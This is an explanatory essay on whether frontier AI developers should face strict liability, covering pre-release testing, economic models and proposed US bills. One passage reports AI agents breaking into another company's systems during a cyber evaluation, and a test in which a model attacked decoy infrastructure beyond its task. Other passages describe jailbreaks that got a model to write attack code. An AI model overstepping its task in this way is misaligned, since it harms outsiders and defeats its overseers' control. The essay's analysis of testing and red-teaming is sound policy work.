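# Strict liability and the testing of frontier AI models before release

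## Testing before release, and the legal rules on who pays for harm

Strict liability is a legal rule under which whoever causes a harm must pay for it, even if they took reasonable care to prevent it. Common-law courts apply it to a short list of dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. Some legal scholars and lawmakers want to extend it to companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They want this largely because, they argue, a company that expects to pay for any harm its model causes will test the model more thoroughly and hold it back if the results are bad. Critics reply that such a company might prefer not to look for dangers at all, or might face claims far larger than it could pay. Judging between these views requires knowing what developers already do before a release and what they already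 owe if a model causes harm.

A core developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, designs and trains the underlying model, and only the core developer can test that model before anyone else has it. A deployer, such as a software firm selling a coding assistant, offers or uses a product built on the model. The user types the requests. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and sells it to the public as ChatGPT. Other firms in between may adapt the model or rent out the computers it runs on.

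### What a core developer decides before release

When training ends, the developer only partly knows what the model can do. It can test further, fix the problems it finds by training the model more or putting filters around it, and then test again. It can withhold the model, release it to everyone at once, or release it in stages, starting with a small group and adding others as evidence comes in. Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is the hardest of these choices to undo because the developer cannot recall the copies. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can still repair or withdraw it later.

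Developers publish much of their testing in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers the first model that the company has rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. Some of the tests measured what Astra could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. Astra scored 56 per cent on 322 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, on which human virologists had averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI's security experts also told it to break into a widely used web browser, without giving it any ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

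Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's own experts reported success against hardened software. Different targets or set-ups may explain this (OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 sub-agents at a time), but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on a single group of testers. OpenAI treats all such scores as a lower bound because better prompting or a longer run could raise them.

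Other tests covered the safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI re-ran the jailbreaks it knew from earlier models, used automated attackers to search for new ones, and gave four private firms special access that let them see which layer of protection had blocked their attempts. The in-house search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack code, and OpenAI added protections against them. The four firms found none that met the company's criteria for severity. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, reported that the safeguarded model refused 83 per cent of the requests it ought to refuse. Not every answer in the remaining 17 per cent would be dangerous, but they roughly illustrate residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and repair.

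Developers also test whether a model will do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, describes a test prompted by an accident. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then added decoy targets to the evaluation's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The accident also matters for liability because it shows that testing can injure outsiders before a model is released.

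OpenAI's figures cover only part of the cost of this testing. A measured portion of the automated jailbreak search took about 200,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip or its equivalent, counting only the model under attack and not the programs attacking it. At two dollars an hour (an illustrative price, not OpenAI's), this portion would cost $400,000, which is not much for a company of that size. The testing also took experts' time. For two of the biology tests, 19 and 12 scientists with doctorates first answered the questions to provide a human score for comparison, and 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders spent two days helping OpenAI work out which dangers to measure next.

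Lost time may well be the larger cost, because a developer earns nothing from an unreleased model while rivals keep selling theirs. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back a large training run for later versions until 28 August.

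The tests do not settle the release decision by themselves, since another company could have seen the same results and waited. OpenAI chose to release Astra in stages, at first limiting the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planning to admit more defenders later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, Claude Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant filters lifted, went only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but added that this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

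### Reports of shorter testing

Competition can also lead developers to test less. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models (relayed by Investing.com in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days to evaluate the model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

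All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report and its unnamed sources, so they amount to one piece of evidence. The Astra card contains firmer but narrower evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined how easily people could follow and monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI reports in the card that limited testing time reduced the depth of the institute's analysis, and that the institute could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. But OpenAI had also delayed this same release for safety work. The evidence from this one company is therefore mixed, and it does not show a steady decline in testing across the industry.

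### One incident under four rules

Suppose a core developer tests a model for six weeks, finds a jailbreak, repairs it and releases the model. A small software firm, the deployer, builds a coding assistant on it. A stranger subscribes, discovers another jailbreak, and gets the assistant to find a flaw in a hospital's record system and write a program that exploits it. The hospital loses the use of its computers for four days and spends $3 million to restore them. A patient whose scan comes too late suffers a lasting injury. The police never find the stranger.

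The stranger owes the hospital and the patient compensation, but a claim against them is worthless if nobody can find them. The deployer may have been careless in monitoring its accounts, but a small firm may not have $3 million. The remaining option is to sue the core developer. It has no contract with the hospital, so the claim has to rest on tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them whether or not they had a contract.

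**Negligence** is the default rule. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, and a company that falls short must pay for the resulting harm. The hospital would have to prove breach, which is a failure by the developer to take reasonable care. Courts look at statutes, expert opinion and industry practice. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that falling below industry safety practice counts heavily against a defendant, while obeying the regulations is usually not enough to clear it. The hospital probably loses if other developers also test for six weeks and repair what they find, but its chances are much better if they all run automated searches for jailbreaks and this developer skipped them.

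The hospital must then prove causation, which means showing both that the model wrote the program and that the missing precaution would have made a difference, for instance that an automated search would have found the second jailbreak. The stranger's crime is a further obstacle. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the modern trend, in which a third party's misuse breaks the chain of liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this misuse, given that OpenAI's own list of scenarios for Astra includes the disruption of critical infrastructure. Even so, some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. More basically, the hospital may never find out that an AI model was involved.

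The last issue is damage. Courts readily compensate injuries like the patient's. Compensation for the $3 million is less certain, because courts are more cautious about financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or physical property.

Under **strict liability**, in the general form its supporters have in mind, the hospital would have to prove causation and damage but not breach. The developer could no longer rely on the six weeks of testing and the repair as a defence, and would also pay for harm from the residual risk. A legislature could write such a rule for frontier models. Without one, the hospital would need to fit its case into a form of strict liability that courts already recognise.

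One of these is the rule on **abnormally dangerous activities**. A court would ask how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and whether it is common in the community. If releasing a frontier model qualified, the hospital would not have to prove breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, since only a few firms release such models and the harm could be unusually large, but they note that judges are quite hesitant to add activities to the list. Judges also tend not to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control, which would weaken a claim over an open-weight model. A model that runs on the developer's own servers has arguably never left its control, and the case would be stronger still for harm done during testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

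The other route is **product liability**, the law on harm from defective products. The hospital need not prove carelessness as such, but it must prove that the model had a defect and that the defect caused its loss. It would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Courts have rarely decided whether software is a product, and so far they have most often said it is not, unless it is part of a physical object.

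Then it matters what sort of defect the hospital alleges. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack, and liability for it is strict. But every copy of a model is the same, so a complaint about how a model behaves will usually be a complaint about its design. In many US states, courts judge a design by weighing risk against utility. They ask whether another feasible design would have avoided enough harm to justify its extra cost and any loss of usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, traces this move away from strict liability to the Third Restatement of 1998, guidance that the American Law Institute writes for judges, who often follow it almost as if it were statute. The essay opens by correcting its author's claim, made a week earlier, that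 strict liability also covered design defects.

In the hospital's case, the parties would argue about whether the developer should have made the model refuse more requests. More refusals would make the model less useful to defenders, who decide which security flaws to fix first by using small programs that prove a flaw is real. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing such programs, the model completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with the access reserved for vetted defenders. A jury weighing a stricter design against that loss would be doing much the same as in a negligence case, and the developer's testing and repairs would again be relevant evidence. Strict product liability would therefore help the hospital less than the term suggests, although how much less varies from state to state.

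### The rule in the United States today

For now, a core developer in the United States is liable mainly under negligence law. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes regulation before release as "anemic" and concludes that common-law torts will largely govern the field until that changes. Each state has its own tort law, and states may come to differ over AI misuse as they have over guns. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on general-purpose models. Since then, courts have begun to hear a first batch of suits, several of them over chatbots and suicide, and legislatures have started to pass their own rules. Rulings will probably come slowly, because most tort claims with any merit settle and the rest can take years. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much testing counts as reasonable care, whether a model is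 a product, or when a stranger's crime relieves the developer of liability, so developers have to guess how much testing the law requires.

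## The economic case for making developers pay

A developer that underestimates the need for testing saves money, but much of any resulting harm falls on other people. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. The hospital and its patient had bought nothing from the developer, so neither could have insisted on a safer model or switched to another developer.

Strict liability would make the developer pay this cost, giving it a reason to run any test that prevents more harm than the test costs. The argument holds even if developers care somewhat about outsiders. OpenAI tested Astra at length without a strict liability statute, perhaps partly because a disaster would also have hurt its reputation. But unless a developer gives harm to strangers the same weight as its own losses, it will tend to test too little.

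### One test under three legal rules

Suppose a developer has trained a model that would earn it $1 billion. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm to outsiders after release. A test costs $50 million and finds the flaw, if there is one, 80 per cent of the time. It never raises a false alarm. A repair costs $100 million and removes the flaw. These numbers are illustrative.

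If the developer releases the model untested, the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is $500 million. Five out of every 100 such models have the flaw, and the test finds four of them, so testing and repair reduce the expected harm to $100 million. That prevents $400 million of expected harm at a cost of $50 million for the test and an average of $4 million for repairs, a net gain to society of $346 million.

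Without liability, the developer gains nothing from the test. It would spend $50 million to learn about a danger to other people, and another $100 million if it acted on what it learned. Under strict liability, the test saves the developer $400 million in expected damages, and its net gain is $346 million, the same as society's.

A negligence rule also leads the developer to run the test, provided that courts can judge testing well. A court that knew these figures would call it careless to skip a $54 million precaution against $400 million of harm. A developer that skipped the test would then expect to pay $500 million in damages, or $400 million if the court excluded harm from flaws the test would have missed, so it would save money by running the test.

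| Expected cost | No test | Test and repair |
|---|---|---|
| To the developer, without liability | $0 | $54m |
| To the developer, under negligence | $500m | $54m |
| To the developer, under strict liability | $500m | $154m |
| To society | $500m | $154m |

Strict liability and negligence therefore lead developers to run the same test. They differ in who bears the remaining $100 million of expected harm from flaws that the test misses. This matters for fairness to victims, but the economic case for strict liability is that making developers bear that harm also changes what they decide to release.

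### Care, and whether to act at all

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) is the standard economic comparison of the two rules. It separates a person's care level, or how carefully they do something, from their activity level, or how much of it they do, if any. A driver's care includes keeping to the speed limit, and his activity level is the number of miles he drives. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, so each extra mile adds some expected harm. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for these accidents, so he can ignore the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he drives carefully and also skips any trip that is worth less to him than its expected harm.

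The same reasoning applies to a business that endangers strangers, such as a taxi firm in a competitive market. Let *x* be the care the firm takes and *y* the number of rides it sells. Each ride costs *c(x)* to provide, which rises with care, and does expected harm *l(x)* to pedestrians, which falls with care. If passengers get a total benefit of *b(y)* from their rides, the net benefit to society is:

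*W* = *b(y)* − *y·c(x)* − *y·l(x)*

A strictly liable firm bears both *c(x)* and *l(x)*, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes their sum. Competition lowers the fare to that sum, and passengers buy only rides worth at least the fare to them. The firm and its passengers, each acting in their own interest, therefore choose the care and the number of rides that maximize *W*.

Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays no damages, so its fare excludes expected accident losses, *l(x)*. Rides are too cheap, and passengers take too many. With no liability, rides are also too cheap, and the firm has no reason to take care. Shavell therefore ranks strict liability first, negligence second and no liability last when the victims are strangers who cannot affect the risk.

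Courts could in principle find people negligent for driving too much, but they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, and Shavell doubts that they could. He adds that people will neglect any other precaution that courts leave out of the standard of care, and gives a firm's research into safer technology as one example.

Suppose, in the worked example, that $30 million of research would raise the test's detection rate from 80 to 90 per cent. The remaining expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million, and the additional repairs would cost $500,000 on average. A strictly liable developer would gain a net $19.5 million from the research. Under negligence it would probably gain nothing, since a court is unlikely to find a company careless for not using a test that nobody had invented.

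Shavell's ranking depends on the large simplifications that lawsuits cost nothing, courts judge care without error, and injurers pay in full. He also sets monopoly aside. The few companies that train frontier models may already charge well above cost, and if so, a further price rise could cut use too far. If the victims are customers who understand the risk, negligence works just as well, because they count the danger as part of the price. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for harm to outsiders like the hospital.

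The hospital could also have protected itself, for example by keeping backups or fixing known software flaws. If it could always recover its full loss, it would have less reason to do so. Lawmakers could address this by reducing or refusing damages to careless victims, but Shavell proves that no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives about how much of their activity to do. For that, the developer and the hospital would each have to bear the whole loss. He prefers strict liability where controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. He explains the old rules on wild animals this way, since keeping a tiger is an unusual choice and living near one is part of ordinary life. Running a hospital's computers is also part of ordinary life.

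Courts reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, such as keeping tigers, and the release of powerful models may not stay uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should drop this restriction. Shavell's 1980 article was more cautious about the law as a whole. It conceded that its analysis could not explain why negligence remains the usual rule, and suggested that the costs of wider liability, such as more disputes, might be part of the answer.

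### Releasing a model that has passed its tests

A core developer's activity level includes whether it releases a model, to how many people, and whether it publishes the model's parameters. Suppose the model from the worked example passes the test. Of every 100 such models, 96 pass, and one of those still has the flaw. The chance of a flaw is now about 1.04 per cent, and the expected harm from release is $104 million. Suppose also that a rival released a similar model during the testing, so release is now worth only $80 million to the developer. Release would leave society $24 million worse off on average. A strictly liable developer withholds the model, because it expects to pay more in damages than it would earn. Under negligence, the developer has already done everything a court would require, so it releases the model and keeps the $80 million.

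If the developer had known from the start that the model was worth only $80 million, it would have dropped the model without testing it under strict liability, because it would have had to pay $154 million for testing, repair and the remaining harm. Under negligence, its costs would have been only $54 million, so it would have tested and released the model. Strict liability can therefore reduce testing when it stops a project altogether.

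With these numbers, the two rules lead to different release decisions only if the model is worth between $54 million and $154 million. A flagship model that earns billions would be released under either rule. Strict liability would hold back such a model only if the expected harm left after testing were also in the billions, and the actual harm might then exceed what the company could pay. The argument about activity levels seems to matter most for releases that add little revenue, such as a minor upgrade, a free open-weight version, or an early launch that gains a few weeks on a rival.

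The difference also depends on courts keeping the release decision out of the negligence inquiry. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil expects them to do so. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he points out, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Before GPT-5's release, Weil predicted that OpenAI would probably not be liable if it ran all the standard tests and someone then jailbroke the model to run a huge internet scam, even if OpenAI's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to work.

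That last prediction is open to doubt. Shavell himself expected courts to take the activity level into account where they could easily tell what it should be. A jury might also well call it careless to release a model whose safeguards the company expected to fail. Weil's point is more convincing for a model that has passed every customary test and still carries some risk. He thinks the responsible course may then be to wait until safety methods improve, but negligence law gives the developer little reason to wait.

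Weil applies the same reasoning to the worry about innovation. He argues that strict liability would discourage a release only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and that developers should be cautious at that point. This is right if the benefits go to the developer and its paying customers, but it is less clear if a model also helps many people who pay nothing for it.

### Acting without agreement on the risk

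The usual economic remedy for an externality is a tax, but Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability for AI. A tax makes sense for carbon dioxide because economists can estimate how much a tonne adds to climate change, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. With AI, Weil expects it to be hard to estimate in advance how much risk a given model adds, but easier, though not always possible, to trace an injury back to the model afterwards.

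But harm that nobody traces to the developer, as the hospital's might be, costs the developer nothing. In the worked example, the test would still pay for itself as long as victims could trace about one harm in seven. The release decision is more sensitive to tracing, since a strictly liable developer would go ahead with the $80 million release if it expected victims to trace fewer than about 77 per cent of the harms. Imperfect tracing may therefore remove the incentive to hold back a release while leaving much of the incentive to test.

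Weil's other main argument, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), is that liability requires no prior agreement on the size of the risk. Some researchers think advanced AI could destroy humanity, and others think the danger is exaggerated. A regulator who wanted to require the $50 million test would first have to settle on a probability and defend it against both camps. Under liability, a developer that thinks its model is safe can release it, but must pay for the harm if it turns out to be wrong.

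Developers understand the abilities and weak points of their own models better than any agency does, and liability encourages them to use that knowledge. Under detailed regulation, a company has a reason to meet each requirement but little reason to go further. If it has to pay for any harm its models cause, it also has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

But the amount of testing then depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong. If the developer in the example believed that the chance of a flaw was 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, it would expect the test to save only $40 million in damages and would skip it, even though this would cost society $346 million. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to check its estimate, but an overconfident company may see no need. Weil's remedy is to require developers to carry liability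 insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then also have to convince an insurer that the risk was low, and Weil expects insurers to be more cautious than developers.

Weil's 2025 article replied to another legal scholar, Frazier (2025), whose *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argued that it would be premature to rely mainly on tort law while safety practices are still changing and few people fully understand the technology. Frazier warned that judges might shape the industry in ways they did not intend, and that state officials might lack the expertise to enforce their own laws. Companies might also face dozens of different state laws, which would burden small firms most. Frazier wanted Congress to prevent this. At the time, the US Senate was considering a ten-year ban on many state AI rules.

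Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argues that if governments know too little to write good rules, they should leave the choice of precautions to developers and charge them for any harm that results. He has a good answer to Frazier's worry about judges on the question of breach, since under strict liability a judge does not need to decide which tests a careful developer would run. The judge would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which is also a difficult technical question in a case like the hospital's.

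Weil replies to the concern about conflicting state laws that strict liability gives developers no list of requirements, so states would have no requirements to make inconsistent. A developer would have the same task everywhere, to make its model safe enough to justify the damages it might owe. This is mostly right about testing, although states could still disagree about which models and harms the rule covers. Weil and Frazier disagree partly because they have different laws in mind. Frazier's examples include a bill that would make developers write safety protocols before deployment, and Weil's argument does not defend such rules.

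Frazier and Weil are also closer than their exchange suggests. Frazier thinks lawsuits are "unquestionably warranted" in cases like the one a mother brought against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. He objects to making such suits the main way of governing AI at this stage. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, Weil calls his own proposals "much more controversial" than his account of existing law.

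### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

An externality is a reason to make somebody pay for the harm, but it does not determine whether that should be the model's developer, the deployer or the user. Economists who study tort law often favour the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Making that party pay gives it a reason to take the precaution that costs society least.

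The core developer is probably best placed to fix flaws in the model itself, because it alone controls the model before release. A single repair also protects every product that runs on the model. If 500 deployers each spent $1 million searching for the same jailbreak, they would spend $500 million in total, ten times what the developer in the worked example spends on its test. Even then, they might only be able to add their own filters, since they often cannot change the model's parameters. Weil likewise believes that AI companies are best placed to find ways to protect outsiders. His examples include changes to a system's basic design, research into how models work internally, and testing before release, which could include wide use inside the company.

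But Weil writes about AI companies in general and does not compare the firms that train models with the firms that build products on them. A deployer knows who its customers are and may notice that one of them is asking for attack code. The hospital can back up its records for much less than a developer would have to spend to make every possible attack fail. The deployer or even the victim may be the cheapest avoider of dangers that arise from one particular use. With open-weight models, the developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies, but only the developer could have kept the parameters private.

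Making the developer solely liable could also make deployers careless. A deployer that never pays for accidents has less reason to monitor user accounts, unless its contract with the developer makes it repay some of the damages. When both can reduce the harm, it may therefore be a mistake to put all the liability on the cheapest avoider.

### Dividing liability between a developer and a professional

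*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this problem with a mathematical model of an AI firm and a professional who relies on its system. The professional might be a doctor choosing between a safe, established drug and surgery, which benefits the doctor more but badly harms the patient if conditions are unfavourable. Before choosing, the doctor can buy a recommendation from the AI firm. The recommendation is correct if the system is working reliably, but no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating.

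Both the AI firm and the doctor can help prevent harm to the patient. The firm can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the doctor cannot see how much it has spent. The doctor can pay to check a recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations but not all. If the patient is harmed, the doctor's reputation suffers regardless of who pays the damages.

When the doctor is liable, she makes the right decisions given the system's accuracy. She checks when a check is worth its cost and operates only when the expected benefits justify it. The AI firm, however, invests nothing in improving on freely available technology, because it owes no damages and the doctor will not pay extra for accuracy she cannot see.

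When the AI firm is liable, it invests in making its system more reliable. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that surgery would do $1 million of harm, and that the doctor follows favourable recommendations without checking them. The firm pays only if surgery is the wrong choice, the system is hallucinating, and its recommendation, which is then a coin toss, favours surgery. Cutting the hallucination rate by one percentage point saves the firm $1,000 in expected damages per case. If the doctor's checks catch 80 per cent of hallucinations, the saving falls to $200, so careful doctors can weaken the firm's incentive to improve its product.

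Making the firm liable also lets the doctor pass damages on to it by following the AI's advice, so she may check the advice too little and operate too often. A doctor with a valuable reputation may instead become too cautious. Because she knows she will have little reason to check the AI's advice later, she may choose the safe treatment even when surgery with a check would have been better.

Whether it is better to make the doctor or the developer liable depends on how accurate the AI already is. For high-risk decisions, making the doctor liable can be better only if checking is worthwhile and the AI has an intermediate level of accuracy, good enough to use but not to trust unchecked. Above a certain level of accuracy, making the developer liable is always better, because it leads to further investment and the doctor's checks are less valuable. For low-risk decisions, making the developer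 liable is better at every level of accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may shift from professional liability to developer liability as AI improves.

They also consider two compromises. If the firm were liable only when the doctor had checked its advice, doctors would check too much, sometimes just to escape liability. Once the AI became accurate enough for them to stop checking, the firm would owe nothing and would stop investing. Splitting the damages gives both sides some reason to take care, but increasing one side's share weakens the other's incentive.

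The case for making the AI firm liable depends heavily on the assumption that its investment is hidden. If doctors could observe the system's accuracy, they would pay more for a better one, and De Chiara and colleagues show that making the doctor liable would then produce the right amount of both checking and investment. They consider hidden investment realistic because developers often keep their training data and designs secret. But trustworthy public test results would weaken this argument for developer liability, at least where the buyer can judge the results and expects to pay for mistakes.

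The result also does not carry over directly to the attack on the hospital. The doctor wants the AI to be accurate and can pay damages if she relies on it carelessly, whereas the stranger wanted to do harm and the police never found him. One of the main reasons for making the user liable is to preserve the user's incentive to check the model's output, which serves no purpose when the user is an attacker. That leaves the choice between the developer and the deployer, which this analysis does not cover. De Chiara and colleagues also assume a single AI firm, with no rival that might release first, and accept that the best rule would change if either side could not pay in full.

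## Laws and bills that would impose strict liability on model developers

A legislature could make developers pay for harm by building on either of two existing doctrines. It could declare the training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Or it could declare a model a product, settling a question that courts have answered inconsistently, though victims would still have to prove a defect. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, published a template bill of each kind for state legislators to introduce.

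The Future of Life Institute has supported strict liability since at least 2023. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) urged the European Union to adopt it for general-purpose AI, including open-source systems, whether commercial or not. The institute's advice to the US Senate (Future of Life Institute, 2024) limited it to the most advanced systems. For systems one step below, courts would have presumed the developer negligent unless it proved otherwise. The two bills of 2026 drop that middle tier, and the stricter one applies only when the harm is very large.

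### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), or ARCH Act, is a bill that would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". Harm counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The bill covers companies that control a model capable of such harm and have used more than 10²⁶ basic computing operations in a training run. That figure is in brackets in the text, so a state could choose another.

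A developer would have few defences. It could not argue that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design, and a good testing record would not help it. It could still deny that its model caused the harm, or argue that its contribution was too remote. If one company trained a base model and another frontier developer trained it further, a victim could collect the full damages from either, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other.

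Deployers and users are not liable under the ARCH Act, and a contract that made them reimburse the developer would be void. They would remain liable under other law. For example, a deployer that carelessly overlooked a customer's requests for attack code could still be sued for negligence, so deployers should still have a reason to monitor accounts.

The hospital would probably recover nothing under this bill. Its $3 million loss is far below the threshold, and a court might not regard four days without computers at one hospital as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would apply more clearly if the same attack had shut down hospitals across a state.

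The thresholds could also cover harm spread across many separate incidents, because Tsalidis adds together all the deaths that one company's models cause over 12 months. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 100 people in 100 separate incidents, the developer would be strictly liable, just as it would be for one attack with a biological weapon. But a family suing over one of those deaths would also have to prove that the company's models caused the other 99.

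The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, predicts that strict liability will give developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". But the bill's operative clauses don't mention testing. As in the worked example, testing lowers a developer's liability only by reducing harm. A developer that tested thoroughly would owe as much for the same disaster as one that did not test at all. Developers are therefore free to choose whichever tests prevent the most harm, including tests unknown to courts and regulators. The bill also gives them no new reason to look for a flaw that would cause $900 million of property damage and no other catastrophic harm.

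### Testing as evidence in a product liability case

The institute's other bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, sets no minimum level of harm. It designates a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Courts would use their existing doctrines to decide whether a model was defective, but they would also have to consider several listed factors. One is whether the developer's pre-release testing was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence" given what the model could do and how people would foreseeably use it.

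Under the bill, this testing includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, attempts to break the safeguards, tests in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity, trials of the human controls under realistic conditions, and new tests after a major change to the model. The people attacking the safeguards should have enough independence, expertise, time and access. In a suit over Astra, OpenAI could cite the four outside firms that searched for jailbreaks, while the plaintiff could argue that the UK institute ran short of time.

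The worked example shows how this would reward testing directly. Suppose, again for illustration, that when the flaw causes harm, a court finds the model defective 90 per cent of the time if the developer skipped the test and 40 per cent if it ran the test. The developer then expects to pay $450 million in damages without the test and $40 million with the test and any repair. Of the $410 million it saves, $360 million comes from preventing harm and $50 million from having a better defence in court. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would save only by preventing harm.

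Because the product bill rewards the testing itself, a worthless test that impressed the court just as much would cut the developer's expected damages from $450 million to $200 million without preventing any harm. The requirement that tests be rigorous and independent guards against this only if judges and juries can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. The developer in the example would also pay only $40 million of the $100 million of harm that remains after testing, so it would have less reason to withhold a model that had passed. In both respects, the bill is closer to negligence than to the general form of strict liability.

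For at least six years after release, developers would have to keep test results, logs, incident reports and records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. Following regulations or industry standards would count in a developer's favour but would not by itself defeat a claim, whereas it would under the safe harbours in some other proposals.

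Under this bill, distributors and deployers could also be liable if their own conduct helped cause the harm, although the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for concentrating on developers because they alone control the training data, testing and safety mechanisms. The hospital could sue both the software firm and the core developer, and if it won against both, it could collect the full damages from whichever one could pay. The hospital would still have to prove a defect, and state law would still determine whether it could recover purely financial losses.

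### Bills in Congress

Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would cover nearly any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, not only frontier models. Victims could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, giving inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about it. They could also sue if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. Liability for this last claim is strict, so it would apply even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

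Testing matters most to the claim of careless design, because the bill defines design to include training, testing and auditing. A victim could therefore sue a developer for testing carelessly. For defective designs, the bill also requires the victim to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. It is unclear whether this requirement also covers the strict claim, because the provision cites the careless design claim by number but uses the strict claim's phrase "unreasonably dangerous". If courts applied the requirement to both, most strict claims over a model's behaviour would depend on the usual comparison of risk and usefulness.

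The AI LEAD Act covers financial injury, which would help the hospital. However, the Act lists only federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as parties who may sue. The hospital might therefore need an attorney general to bring the case, even though some section headings refer to harm to businesses. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

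The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, according to a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The firm thinks this could raise objections of unfairness. It would also matter for testing, because developers can't go back and do pre-release testing on models they have already released. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would override only conflicting state laws and let states adopt stronger ones. It would therefore not prevent a state from passing the ARCH Act. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as introduced.

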